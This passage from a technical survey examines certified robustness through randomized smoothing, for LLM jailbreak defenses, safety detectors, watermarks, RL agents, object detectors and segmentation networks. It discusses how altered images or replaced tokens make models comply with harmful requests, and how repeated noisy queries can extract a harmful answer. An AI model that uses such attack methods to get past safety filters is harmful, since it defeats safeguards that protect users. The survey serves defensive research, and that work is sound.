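This kind of certificate is only as reliable as its judge. Seferis and colleagues reply that a strong language model can tell harmful answers from harmless ones almost perfectly, and that even a poor judge does not necessarily invalidate the certificate.

Suppose the judge mislabels a share e of the answers, equally often in both directions. If a share p of the noisy answers is truly harmless, the judge labels a share q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e as harmless. Solving for p gives

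p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is 0.944, and at a noise level of 0.5 the certified radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The correction raises the radius because such errors pull the observed share toward one half. If q is above one half and e is below one half, the true share is therefore at least q, so one can safely use q without knowing e.

This argument fails if the judge errs more often in one direction. Suppose it approves every harmless answer but also 20% of the harmful ones. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge approves 56%, and the system certifies that most answers are harmless when most are harmful. A safe correction needs an upper limit m on the share of harmful answers that the judge approves. The true harmless share is then at least (q − m)/(1 − m), which is less than q.

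The error rate must also hold for the noisy answers to the specific prompt, which all concern the same subject. A judge that is 99% accurate overall could be wrong about nearly every answer on one subject. Without a correction for the judge's errors, the certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, even if that verdict is wrong.

### Fewer runs for a smaller radius

Generating an answer takes much longer than classifying an image, so the number of runs matters more. Seferis and colleagues estimate that n runs give, on average, a share of about

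1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited runs would give, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), or 3.29 for α = 0.001. The estimate assumes that the winning class has at least 70% of the votes on nearly every input. The table compares it with the largest radius that n runs can certify, which requires all of them to agree. The times are for four graphics cards.

| Runs | Estimated share of the ideal radius | Largest possible radius | Time |
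|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 1.50σ | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 83% | 2.46σ | 38 s |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3.20σ | not reported |

They tested the method on the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, with the language model Gemma 2 as the judge and a noise level of 0.5. The prompts were harmful requests from an earlier study, in which an altered image made a model comply with them. On average, 100 runs gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 runs and half of the radius from 10,000, close to the predicted 56% and 49%. The share of prompts certified at a given radius fell less, and was about 10% lower with 100 runs than with 1,000 and 15% lower than with 10,000.

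The average radius from 10,000 runs was similar to those of image classifiers. However, one of the four requests shown in detail got no certificate, because the model mostly complied with it under noise. A handful of runs is enough to detect such a case and skip the rest. Any number of runs up to about 50 takes about 1.6 seconds in total, because the graphics cards process them in parallel.

### A vote or a single answer

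The certificate's guarantee depends on how the system produces its answer. If it takes a vote over many noisy answers, no attack within the radius can change the winning class. If it runs the model once on one noisy copy, as a policy-smoothed agent does to choose its actions, the certificate only bounds a probability. Suppose 99.9% of the noisy answers are harmless without an attack. By the basic inequality, at least 98.2% remain harmless under an attack with ε/σ = 1, and at least 86% with ε/σ = 2.

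A rate of 98.2% may be too low for a public system, because an attacker can repeat the query and get fresh noise each time. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be as high as 60%.

A voting system avoids this problem but still has to choose a text to return. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for language models that randomly damages copies of a prompt, repairs them by paraphrasing or similar operations, and votes on whether to answer. If refusal wins, the system returns one of the refusals from the vote. If answering wins, it generates a fresh answer to the prompt as received. The judge never evaluated that answer, so the vote doesn't cover its content.

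A system that runs a judge on every answer could simply block those the judge labels harmful. This requires no noise, and every returned answer has the judge's approval, whatever the size of the attack. A vote is more useful when each class is acceptable in itself. For example, "move forward" and "stop" are both legitimate robot commands, so a filter would pass either one, even if an attack had replaced one with the other.

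Some voting defenses for text offer a weaker guarantee. The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that a vote over 100 copies refuses with 99% probability if each copy of the attacked prompt leads to a refusal with a probability of at least 65%. The vote strengthens an existing tendency to refuse, but the theorem doesn't show that this tendency survives a new attack, and it gives no certified radius. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that votes over copies with random character changes, assumes that changing enough characters of an attack always disables it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a stated probability, but the guarantee still depends on how easily character changes disable the attack.

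### Noise for words

A worst-case certificate for text needs noise whose effect is known for every possible attack. Gaussian noise doesn't apply to words, so researchers hide or replace words at random. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify a safety detector, a language model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. They apply the noise to tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

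Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt. A noisy copy of the attacked prompt can match one of the original only if the noise hides all d positions, which happens with probability βᵈ. The proof has to assume that the detector fails on all other copies. If it flags a share p of the copies of the original, it flags at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

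of the copies of the attacked prompt. With β = 0.1, a single replaced token could lower the share from 100% to 10%, so a majority vote would certify nothing.

Chen and colleagues therefore set a very low threshold, flagging a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about 1 in 22,000) look harmful. At this threshold, the certificate from hiding tokens can cover at most 4 replaced tokens with β = 0.1 and 7 with β = 0.25. Replacing tokens with random ones gives a certificate at least as good for the same p, although the difference is small when the vocabulary is large. With a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius in their tests fell to zero for both kinds of noise.

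The experiments used 50 harmful requests and a million noisy copies of each. With random replacement and β = 0.1, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens anywhere in the prompt, compared with 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. In a second setting, the defender adds padding after the prompt and applies noise to everything except the first ten tokens. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens in this setting. This radius is the number of replaced tokens in the noisy region, not the length of text that an attacker may append. Neither certificate covers insertions or deletions.

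The radius of 2.02 is close to the useful limit. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that these requests stay harmful with up to 2.12 tokens replaced, on average, so a detector with a much larger radius would have to flag prompts that are no longer harmful. The limit is higher for longer prompts, but the certified radius grows less. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, while the certified radius rose only to 6.62, with β = 0.25.

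The low threshold also means that detection requires a lot of computation. An attack at the edge of the radius may leave as few as 1 in 22,000 copies flagged, so a deployed detector would need about 100,000 runs for a 99% chance of seeing even one flagged copy.

All these certificates are for a class label. Chen and colleagues also describe how a judge could extend the method to generated text, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. The difficulty comes from the threshold. An alarm can reasonably go off when 1 in 22,000 copies looks harmful, but a guarantee that at least 1 in 22,000 answers is harmless would be worthless. With masking noise and β = 0.25, replacing a single token limits the guaranteed share of harmless answers to 25%.

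### Class labels and final answers from a language model

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, ChatGPT-3.5, as the classifier. The method shortens the text to its most important words, makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards copies whose meaning has drifted, and takes a vote. It certifies the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles, and the answers to mathematical word problems. For the word problems, it certifies only the final number, not the explanation leading to it.

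| Method | Certified output | Permitted change | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Harmful or safe | Tokens anywhere in the prompt | 2.02 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Harmful or safe | Tokens after the first ten | 6.41 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentiment | Words in the shortened text | 1.58 words |
| Wang and colleagues | News topic | Words in the shortened text | 3.51 words |
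| Wang and colleagues | Final number | Words in the shortened text | 1.16 words |

Discarding the drifted copies increases the CluCERT radii only slightly; without this step, they are 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. It also weakens the proof, because the winning label's share must be calculated over all the noisy copies, not only those that pass the filter. Another gap is that the proof relies on a replaced word being completely hidden, but the synonym that replaces it depends on the original word.

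The bound contains an approximation. Suppose the winning label has 90% of the votes and the noise leaves 42% of the words unchanged. If an attacker replaces one word, the standard bound for this kind of noise guarantees the label only 48% of the votes. CluCERT multiplies the possible loss of 42 points by the label's 90% share, which raises the bound to 52%, enough for a certificate. This step assumes that the prediction is independent of which words remain, so the CluCERT radii are estimates. They also don't cover changes to the original text that alter which words remain after shortening.

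### Changing the text and the image together

An attacker who can change both the prompt and the image is harder to guard against, because separate certificates for the two don't combine. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of a harmful input. A change to the text could lower this share to 65%, and a change to the image with ε/σ = 1 could lower it to 61%. Either change alone leaves a majority, but making the image change after the text change could lower the share from 65% to 27%.

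Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive the exact worst case when the text and image are both changed. They randomly replace tokens in the text and add Gaussian noise to the image. For each possible number of changed tokens, the calculation requires finding only one threshold on the combined likelihood ratio, which takes less than a second.

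They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text, using memes that are harmful only when the picture and caption are combined. The filter classifies each as safe on its own. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 for the image alone. The average number of appended tokens covered was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignores changes to the image. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average number covered fell to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text alone. Changing one or two words is often enough to make such a combination harmless.

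The image radii look large because Delattre and colleagues use the same low threshold as Chen and colleagues. An input that the filter flags in only half of the noisy copies has an image radius of 3.91σ at this threshold, but would have a radius of zero under a majority vote. Certifying one input takes about 500 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version takes 44 seconds but gives smaller radii.

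### Three certificates for one watermark

Center smoothing can bound how much an attack on an image generator's latent vector changes the picture, but a user may only want to know whether a picture is AI-generated. Some generators mark their images with a watermark, a hidden string of bits that a decoder can read. A detector compares the decoded bits with the correct ones and reports a watermark if enough match. An attacker may try to remove the watermark from a generated image or forge it in a real photograph.

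*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* certifies this task in three ways, using a watermark of 30 bits and a threshold of 83%, or 25 matching bits:

- **One label per bit.** The decoder's noisy outputs vote on each bit, and the certificate counts the bits whose radius is large enough.
- **Many labels.** Each position that holds a 1 is a label, and the certificate bounds how many of the correct labels an attack can change.
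- **A number.** The output is the share of matching bits, and percentile smoothing bounds its median.

The number gave the lowest certified rates of both missed watermarks and false alarms in tests with 10,000 noisy copies per image and a noise level of 0.1. The paper attributes this to correlations between the bits, which the other two methods don't use as well.

Suppose each bit is correct in 90% of the noisy copies. Certifying each bit separately gives a radius of 1.28σ, beyond which no bits are certified. Certifying the number of matching bits instead gives a radius that depends on how the errors are distributed among the copies. If the errors are independent, 92.7% of the copies have at least 25 matching bits, and the watermark is safe up to 1.45σ. If every copy has exactly three wrong bits, all copies pass the threshold, and only the number of samples limits the radius. If the errors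 all occur in the same 10% of the copies, certifying the number has no advantage over certifying each bit.

Training the watermark on noisy images greatly reduced the certified rate of missed watermarks and slightly reduced the rate of false alarms. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Smoothing also helped against ordinary image compression: at the strongest compression tested, the original detector missed 25% of the watermarks, while the smoothed one missed almost none.

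For a fixed threshold, certifying the number is equivalent to having a judge label each noisy copy "watermarked" or "not watermarked" and taking a majority vote, because the median is above the threshold when most copies are. This judge only counts matching bits, so unlike a language model, it always applies its criterion correctly. But the criterion is narrower than the user's question, since an image from a generator that adds no watermark would correctly be labelled "not watermarked".

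## How far the certificates lie from what attacks achieve

A certificate and an attack bound a model's worst-case performance from opposite sides. If a certificate guarantees an agent an average reward of 90, and an attack of the permitted size lowers the reward to 150, the worst possible attack leaves it between 90 and 150. A wide gap can mean that the model has a weakness the attack missed, or is more robust than the proof can show. Surviving an attack doesn't show which is true, because a stronger attack may still succeed, as *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out.

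### The smoothed object detector

Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed YOLOv3 detector with Dense Adversary Generation, a method that changes an image in small steps until the detector misclassifies the objects. Twenty steps within the certified attack size reduced recall by only 1.1%, whereas the certificate allows a loss of about half the detections at a minimum objectness score of 0.8. They conclude that their bound is probably quite loose.

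The attack was not very strong, however, because it estimated the direction of each step from 5 noisy copies of the image, while the detector takes its medians over 2,000. Recall measures only lost objects, whereas the certificate is weakest at ruling out false boxes. The result suggests that the bound on lost objects is loose, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could add enough false boxes to bring precision down to its certified level.

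### Agents under attack

Kumar and colleagues designed an attack with a single budget for the whole episode. At each step, the attack looks for actions whose Q-value is well below that of the best action and changes the observation just enough to make the agent prefer one of them. Otherwise, it saves the budget. The attack worked well on undefended agents, and in one-point Pong and Cartpole it pushed their average reward below the level that the certificate guarantees for smoothed agents.

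This comparison shows that the guarantee is worth having, but it can't show how loose the bound is because it involves two different agents. To examine the looseness, Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging the Q-values over 128 noisy copies. The agents did far better than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

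The attack is probably weaker than it could be. It stops as soon as the average Q-value favors the bad action, but a smoothed agent acts on a single noisy copy, which may still favor a good one. A stronger attack would continue until most copies favored the bad action. The attack also uses its budget according to a fixed threshold, chosen from three or four values, whereas the certificate covers an attacker who plans the whole episode perfectly.

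Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap for CROP's tree search, which gives the lowest reward on any path that an attacker could cause. They attacked every observation with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly steps in the most harmful direction while staying within the permitted size. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the attacked reward equaled the certified bound. If the certificate is valid, such a match means that no proof can raise the bound for that episode and no attack of that size can do more damage. But the certificate has 95% confidence for each state that the attacker can perturb, so the overall confidence is only about 60% if there are ten such states.

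These tests also made it easy for the reward under attack to match the certified reward. Wu and colleagues ran the attack once for each setting, from the same starting state as the certificate. Their Freeway guarantees are whole scores from 0 to 3, so small differences in damage can't appear. Their Cartpole episodes lasted only ten steps in this test, which is barely enough time for even a very bad agent to drop the pole. When an attack is too small to change any action, the two rewards match automatically.

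CROP's expectation bound was far below the attacked rewards in every environment. In the Highway driving simulation, agents that used RadialRL or CARRL had a clear gap between their certified and attacked rewards at high noise levels, which Wu and colleagues attribute to either a weak attack or a loose bound. They also found that agents with the same reward under attack could have very different certificates. They see this as a reason to certify agents rather than rely on attacks, but it could also mean that the bounds are looser for some agents than for others.

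### Forecasts tested without certificates

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* measures the benefit of smoothing without computing any certificates. The attacker drives one of the vehicles and alters its past path to distort another vehicle's forecast. The attack changes control inputs, such as acceleration, so that the altered path is physically possible. The smoothed forecast is the average of 20 runs, with noise added either to the past positions or to the control inputs.

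The table gives the average forecast error in meters for the original model and then for the smoothed one. The smoothing used position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT, both at a level of 0.25 meters. With these settings, it reduced the error under every attack tested.

| Situation | Model | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 m | Attack limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, simulator | Trajectron++ | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.66, 0.64 | 2.06, 2.02 |
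| Left turn, simulator | ADAPT | 1.17, 1.16 | 1.87, 1.51 | 2.95, 1.43 |
| German roundabouts | Trajectron++ | 0.12, 0.34 | 4.99, 1.41 | 6.34, 2.71 |
| German roundabouts | ADAPT | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.57 |

The reduction in error ranges from almost nothing to more than two thirds. Training Trajectron++ with control noise helped even more on the roundabouts, cutting the error to 0.49 meters under the smallest attack and 1.10 meters under the largest. But adding control noise of 1 meter to Trajectron++ without retraining it raised the error under the smallest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 meters.

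Some of the figures show that the attack didn't find the worst case. With position noise of 1 meter, ADAPT's error on left turns was 6.58 meters without an attack and 5.72 meters under the largest one. An attacker could have left the path unchanged, so the worst-case error is at least 6.58 meters. The paper doesn't say whether the attack took the smoothing into account. If it targeted the unsmoothed model, the smoothed errors in the table are too favorable.

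These attacks were too large for a certificate to cover. At 99.9% confidence, 20 runs can bound a median only for attacks up to 0.55σ, or 0.14 meters at this noise level. Moving a single past position by 0.25 meters exceeds that. Smoothing can therefore help against an attack even when there are too few runs to certify a bound against it.

### Why a valid bound can be loose

The basic inequality has to hold for every base model that gives an event the same probability under noise. For example, it guarantees that any detector that finds a car in 90% of the noisy copies of an image will still find it in at least 61% of the noisy copies of the attacked image, if the attack has size σ.

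- The first detector misses the car when the noise in one particular direction exceeds 1.28σ. An attack in that direction lowers its success rate to exactly 61%.
- The second misses the car when the noise in that direction exceeds 1.64σ either way. The attack moves the copies toward one limit but away from the other, and the rate falls only to 74%.
- The third misses the car when the noise in the whole image is unusually strong. The attack is tiny compared with the total noise, so the rate stays at almost 90% whatever its direction.

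The bound is tight because the first detector reaches it, but it is loose for the other two. Delattre and colleagues similarly point out that the usual proof for ordinary classifiers doesn't use any limit on how quickly the base model's output can change, which helps explain why smoothed models withstand attacks better than their certificates suggest. CROP's tree search can be tight because it follows the actual game, whereas policy smoothing's bound must hold even for a game in which one early mistake ruins every later reward.

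Combining separate certificates adds more slack. For a car in a box of 40 × 40 pixels, intervals of ±10 pixels for each edge allow the box to shrink to 20 × 20, with an IoU of 0.25. Suppose each edge moves in proportion to the attack's size along one direction, and the four edges' directions are perpendicular. Moving one edge by 10 pixels then takes the full attack budget, so an attack that moves all four equally can move each by only 5. This leaves a box of 30 × 30 with an IoU of 0.56, which passes the threshold of 0.5, but the four separate intervals guarantee only 0.25.

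Comparing two balls makes center smoothing's certified bound 2 to 10 times looser, and the radius of the ball can loosen it far more. For a model that returns a 784-pixel image unchanged, the certified bound for an attack of size 0.5 is nearly 60 times the true change in the output.

Sampling is the last source of slack. When 90% of the noisy copies agree, the certified radius would be 1.28σ with unlimited copies, but 200 copies certify only about 0.9σ at 99.9% confidence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which certifies a classifier with 200 copies, attributes a gap of up to 30 percentage points between its certified accuracy and its robustness under attack to the small sample. Part of that gap arises because the robustness figure counts only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, and because the attacks were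 designed to fool a different model.

### Separating weak proofs from weak attacks

The best test would use a task small enough to calculate the worst attack instead of searching for it. Kumar and colleagues trained a Cartpole agent that sees only the four current measurements, but they didn't attack its smoothed version. For this agent, one could divide the possible states and the attacker's remaining budget into a fine grid and work backward from the last step. At each grid point, one would check every change to the observation that the remaining budget allows and keep the one that leads to the lowest average reward.

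The result would be the true worst case, apart from a small error due to the grid. If it were close to the certified reward, the proof would be nearly tight for this agent, and any attack that did much less damage would be weak. A result well above the certified reward would mean the proof is loose. Recomputing the certificate with exact probabilities would show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

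This calculation is impossible for images, but researchers can at least check that an attack is strong enough to find a known weakness. For box coordinates, they can use a linear model, whose median moves by exactly the certified amount under the worst attack. For agents, Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which an attack reaches their bound. An attack that doesn't reach the certified limit in these cases is too weak to show that a certificate is loose. One that does may still miss the worst perturbation for a neural network, so the test on the real model should also increase the number of noisy copies and starting points until the damage stops growing. For a detector, the test should measure false boxes as well as lost objects.

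### Does a certificate provide security?

A certificate can understate a model's robustness to the attacks it covers and still give users too much confidence. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make deployed models secure. Their main objection is that an attacked input can also be certified. The true label is unknown at deployment, so a large radius may belong to a wrong answer that an attacker has already caused. They conclude that, for now, users can get reliable information only from the absence of a certificate.

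When a certificate gives an interval for the output, it is useful even if the user doesn't know whether an attack took place, as long as any attack is within the certified size. Suppose a detector receives an image that may have been altered and certifies that its smoothed estimate of a car's left edge stays between pixels 493 and 507. If the alteration is within the certified size, the smoothed estimate for the original image also lies in that interval. If that estimate was within 5 pixels of the truth, the true edge lies between 488 and 512. Tests on clean images can show how often the detector is that accurate, but an attacker may choose the images on which it isn't.

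The objection applies less to certificates for total reward. They come from episodes played without an attacker before deployment, and the reward measures whether the agent succeeds, so a policy that reliably chooses bad actions gets a low guarantee. Certificates for single actions, however, apply to bad actions as readily as good ones.

Cullen and colleagues also object that an attacker needn't limit changes by the measure of size that a certificate uses. If all d input values change by the same amount, an L2 certificate of radius r covers changes of at most r/√d each. For the detector's attack size of 0.36 and an image with 500,000 color values, that is about an eighth of a brightness step. Rotating an object can change the image by more than the L2 limit without looking suspicious. The best reply is to certify the relevant kind of change directly, as COMMIT does for rotated cars, but each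 such certificate covers only the changes chosen in advance.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing where no successful attack exists, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them. An attacker with the model's weights can compute them anyway. Knowing the certificates doesn't make an attack within a valid radius possible, but it can save effort in searching for one outside the radius or, for an agent, reveal which steps are easiest to attack.

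Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by warning that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defenses, turning certification into "security theater". A certified average precision of 4.2% is unlikely to have that effect, but a figure such as COMMIT's 100% certified detection is more likely to. That result holds for one simulated car, a limited range of angles, and a detector with no certified accuracy for the position of its bounding box.

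## Smoothing against other certificates for segmentation

Certificates for segmentation are also slow to compute. SegCertify takes 93 seconds for one full-scale street scene, and Massena (2026) argues in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that this inefficiency rules out real-life deployment. Two rival methods from late 2025 don't use smoothing. One limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, so one run is enough for a certificate. The other samples random perturbations and measures how far they move the output.

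### A limit built into the network

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. For a linear layer, this is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. As Brau and colleagues explain, a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In an ordinary network, this product is usually too large to be a useful bound. For example, fifty layers with constants of 1.5 give a bound of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 600 million.

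Massena and colleagues build a segmentation network that keeps the product small. During training, they constrain the weight matrices to preserve lengths and scale down the outputs wherever branches join. The design follows DeepLabV3, a convolutional network. It leaves out attention layers, the core of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A single run then gives every pixel a certified radius, and the sum of the squared radii limits how many pixels one attack can change. It also gives a lower bound on the size of the attack needed to change a given number of pixels. If 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, changing 1,000 of them takes an attack of at least 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32.

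Smoothing relies on a limit of the same type, the basic inequality that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ε/σ. Adding noise guarantees this limit for any base model, but estimating p requires running the model many times.

The Lipschitz method covers several measures of segmentation quality:

- **Pixel accuracy.** Pixels that are already wrong cost the attacker nothing.
- **Missed pixels of one class.** The sum includes only the pixels that truly belong to the class.
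- **Stability.** The sum counts changed labels, whether or not they were correct, so a deployed system can compute it without knowing the true map.
- **IoU of one class.** An attacker can remove true pixels from the class or add false ones, so the algorithm tries every way of dividing the budget between the two.

High overall pixel accuracy can be guaranteed even when the guaranteed IoU for a small class is low. On Cityscapes, the network's IoU for people is 47% without an attack. The guaranteed IoU falls to 32% for an attack of size 0.01, 11% for 0.05 and 4% for 0.1, although the guaranteed pixel accuracy at 0.1 is still 82%. SegCertify has a similar weakness. If people cover 1% of an image and the model abstains on another 6%, an attacker might cause all the abstained pixels to be labelled as people, which would reduce the IoU to 1/7 even if every pixel that really shows a person is certified.

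Averages over images can also be misleading. For the polyp images, an attack needs a size of at least 0.42, on average, to make the network miss 70% of a polyp's pixels. Yet for attacks of size 0.2, the guaranteed limit on missed pixels is 77% on average. A few very stable images probably raise the 0.42 average.

### The cost in accuracy and training

The network has to be trained from scratch with these constraints. With batches of 30 images, training took 2.4 times as long as for an unconstrained network, but with batches of 100 it took only 9% longer, because the extra work depends on the number of updates, not the number of images.

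When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network labeled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same design without constraints. Mean IoU fell further, from 64.6% to 51.8%. Useful certificates require giving up more accuracy than this, because this constrained network's margins were too small. The certified results come from networks trained with a loss setting that enlarges the margins but lowers accuracy. Training on noise causes a comparable loss of accuracy in SegCertify's network.

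### Is one run 600 times faster?

Massena and colleagues compared their method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. SegCertify used an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors.

| Attack size | Method | Runs | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
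| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

They conclude that smoothing needs about 600 times as long to match their certificates. But the table shows that the runs account for little of that time. Going from 60 to 120 runs added only 3 seconds, and going from 60 to 80 added 2.3. Each run therefore takes between 0.05 and 0.12 seconds, so 120 runs take 6 to 14 of the 63 seconds.

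Most of the rest probably goes to calculating a p-value for each pixel, which took about 30 seconds in the unoptimized code of Fischer and colleagues. With 120 runs, a label's count is a whole number from 0 to 120, so a table of 121 p-values covers all million pixels and this step can take almost no time. Smoothing would then be roughly 60 to 140 times slower than the Lipschitz method, which is still too slow for a moving car but fast enough for a scan that a doctor will read the next day.

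The poor results with 60 runs also have a statistical cause. At an attack size of 0.17 and a noise level of 0.3, a label can be certified only if its true probability is above 0.71. Even if all 60 runs agree, that isn't enough evidence to establish this for a million pixels at once, so the noise has to be raised until the network performs badly. Doubling the number of runs removes this problem.

Both methods protect against every attack of the stated size, so the comparison is between guarantees of broadly the same kind. Three differences remain:

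- The Lipschitz figure is a collective count, so unlike SegCertify's it doesn't identify the safe pixels.
- An attack can turn SegCertify's certified labels into abstentions, so its accuracy can fall below the figure in the table.
- The Lipschitz certificate is certain, while SegCertify's holds with 99.9% confidence for each image.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz networks up to a billion parameters, considers even a failure rate of 0.1% unacceptable for security and argues that lowering it takes far more runs. For segmentation, the increase is modest. With a threshold of 0.75 and a million pixels, a pixel needs at least 73 agreeing runs at 99.9% confidence and at least 97 at 99.9999%.

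Another test applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, using pet photographs of 128 × 128 pixels and an attack size of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 runs to certify more than the single-run bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. Smoothing is therefore probably more accurate on Cityscapes because it can use a better network, not because its proof is tighter.

The comparison also covers only small attacks. On street scenes with twice as many pixels, Fischer and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 77% at an attack size of 0.82 by running the network at quarter scale. The Lipschitz network has about the same certified accuracy at an attack size of 0.17. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have trouble matching smoothing when smoothing is given plenty of computation.

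### A bound from random perturbations

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use conformal inference, a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. For Cityscapes, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on some randomly perturbed copies of the image, and record the average of each score and how far it typically strays.
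2. Draw 921 new perturbations from the same distribution. For each, find the largest deviation of any score from its average, measured in units of that score's typical spread.
3. Sort these 921 numbers and take the second largest. Multiplied by each score's spread, it gives an interval for every score.
4. Call a pixel robust if the lowest possible score of its original label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. If the intervals overlap, call it unknown.

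The intervals could fail to cover at least 99% of all perturbations from that distribution only if at most one of the 921 samples came from the most extreme 1%, which has a probability of about 0.1%. The paper states a more cautious 0.3%. Because step 2 uses the largest deviation over the whole map, the guarantee covers all robust pixels together, without a correction for the number of pixels.

For very large outputs, separate intervals can be too wide because they allow every score to reach its extreme at once. An earlier paper from the group, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, addressed this by training a small network to imitate the large one, but this approach fails when many pixels change. The 2025 method instead compresses the sampled outputs to a few dimensions and forms all their weighted averages. It then replaces each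 new output with the nearest of these averages, a step Hashemi and colleagues call a clipping block, and uses conformal inference only to bound the remaining error.

With 8,000 samples, the method took between 5.6 and 18.3 minutes per image on three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Two leading exact verification programs ran out of memory on the same networks. In a check on one street scene, about 3 of a million random perturbations fell outside the bounds, compared with the permitted 1 in 1,000.

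### 0.08% against 39%

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared the simpler version without clipping against published results for SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify. AdaptiveCertify is a variant by Anani and colleagues that falls back to coarser labels. All three used HRNetV2, which has 66 million parameters. The table shows the share of pixels without a certificate.

| Attack size | σ for smoothing | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal inference |
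|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 0.50 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

These figures measure different guarantees. Smoothing protects against every perturbation in the ball, including the one an attacker would choose. Conformal inference covers 99% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball, so an attacker can use one from the other 1%. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, but the difference is large enough to explain the whole result.

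A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million color values. A random perturbation of length r spreads over all of them, so its component in any one direction is only about r/√6,300,000, or r/2,500. That is why the share of unknown pixels hardly grows when the attack size increases fivefold.

Suppose a pixel's label changes at a flat boundary. A formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) implies that 99% of random perturbations of size at most r stay on the correct side if the boundary is more than 2.33r/2,500 away. For every perturbation to stay on that side, the boundary must be more than r away, about 1,100 times as far.

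*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times larger than the smallest successful attack, where d is the number of input values. But *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) calculates that an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random 1% of the dimensions needs one only about 10 times as large as the smallest successful attack.

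The comparison also has smaller mismatches. The conformal method certifies the original network, whereas smoothing certifies the smoothed one. The conformal percentages refer to a map of 256 × 512 labels, while Fischer and colleagues certify all 1024 × 2048. Fischer and colleagues also got better smoothing results by running the network at quarter scale, where SegCertify abstained on only 20% of the pixels at 0.82. Conformal inference is no faster than smoothing, at 210 seconds per image.

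Hashemi and colleagues suggest that robust conformal inference could extend the guarantee to the worst distribution with a modest drawback. That technique allows for distributions that differ from the sampled one by a limited amount. But the distribution of an attacker who always uses the same perturbation differs as much as possible from a uniform one, so no useful limit would include it.

The conformal guarantee is better suited to non-adversarial disturbances, provided that the sampled distribution resembles them. Hashemi and colleagues also tested random darkening of bright pixels, which is closer to what a camera might encounter than perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball.

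### What the extra runs buy

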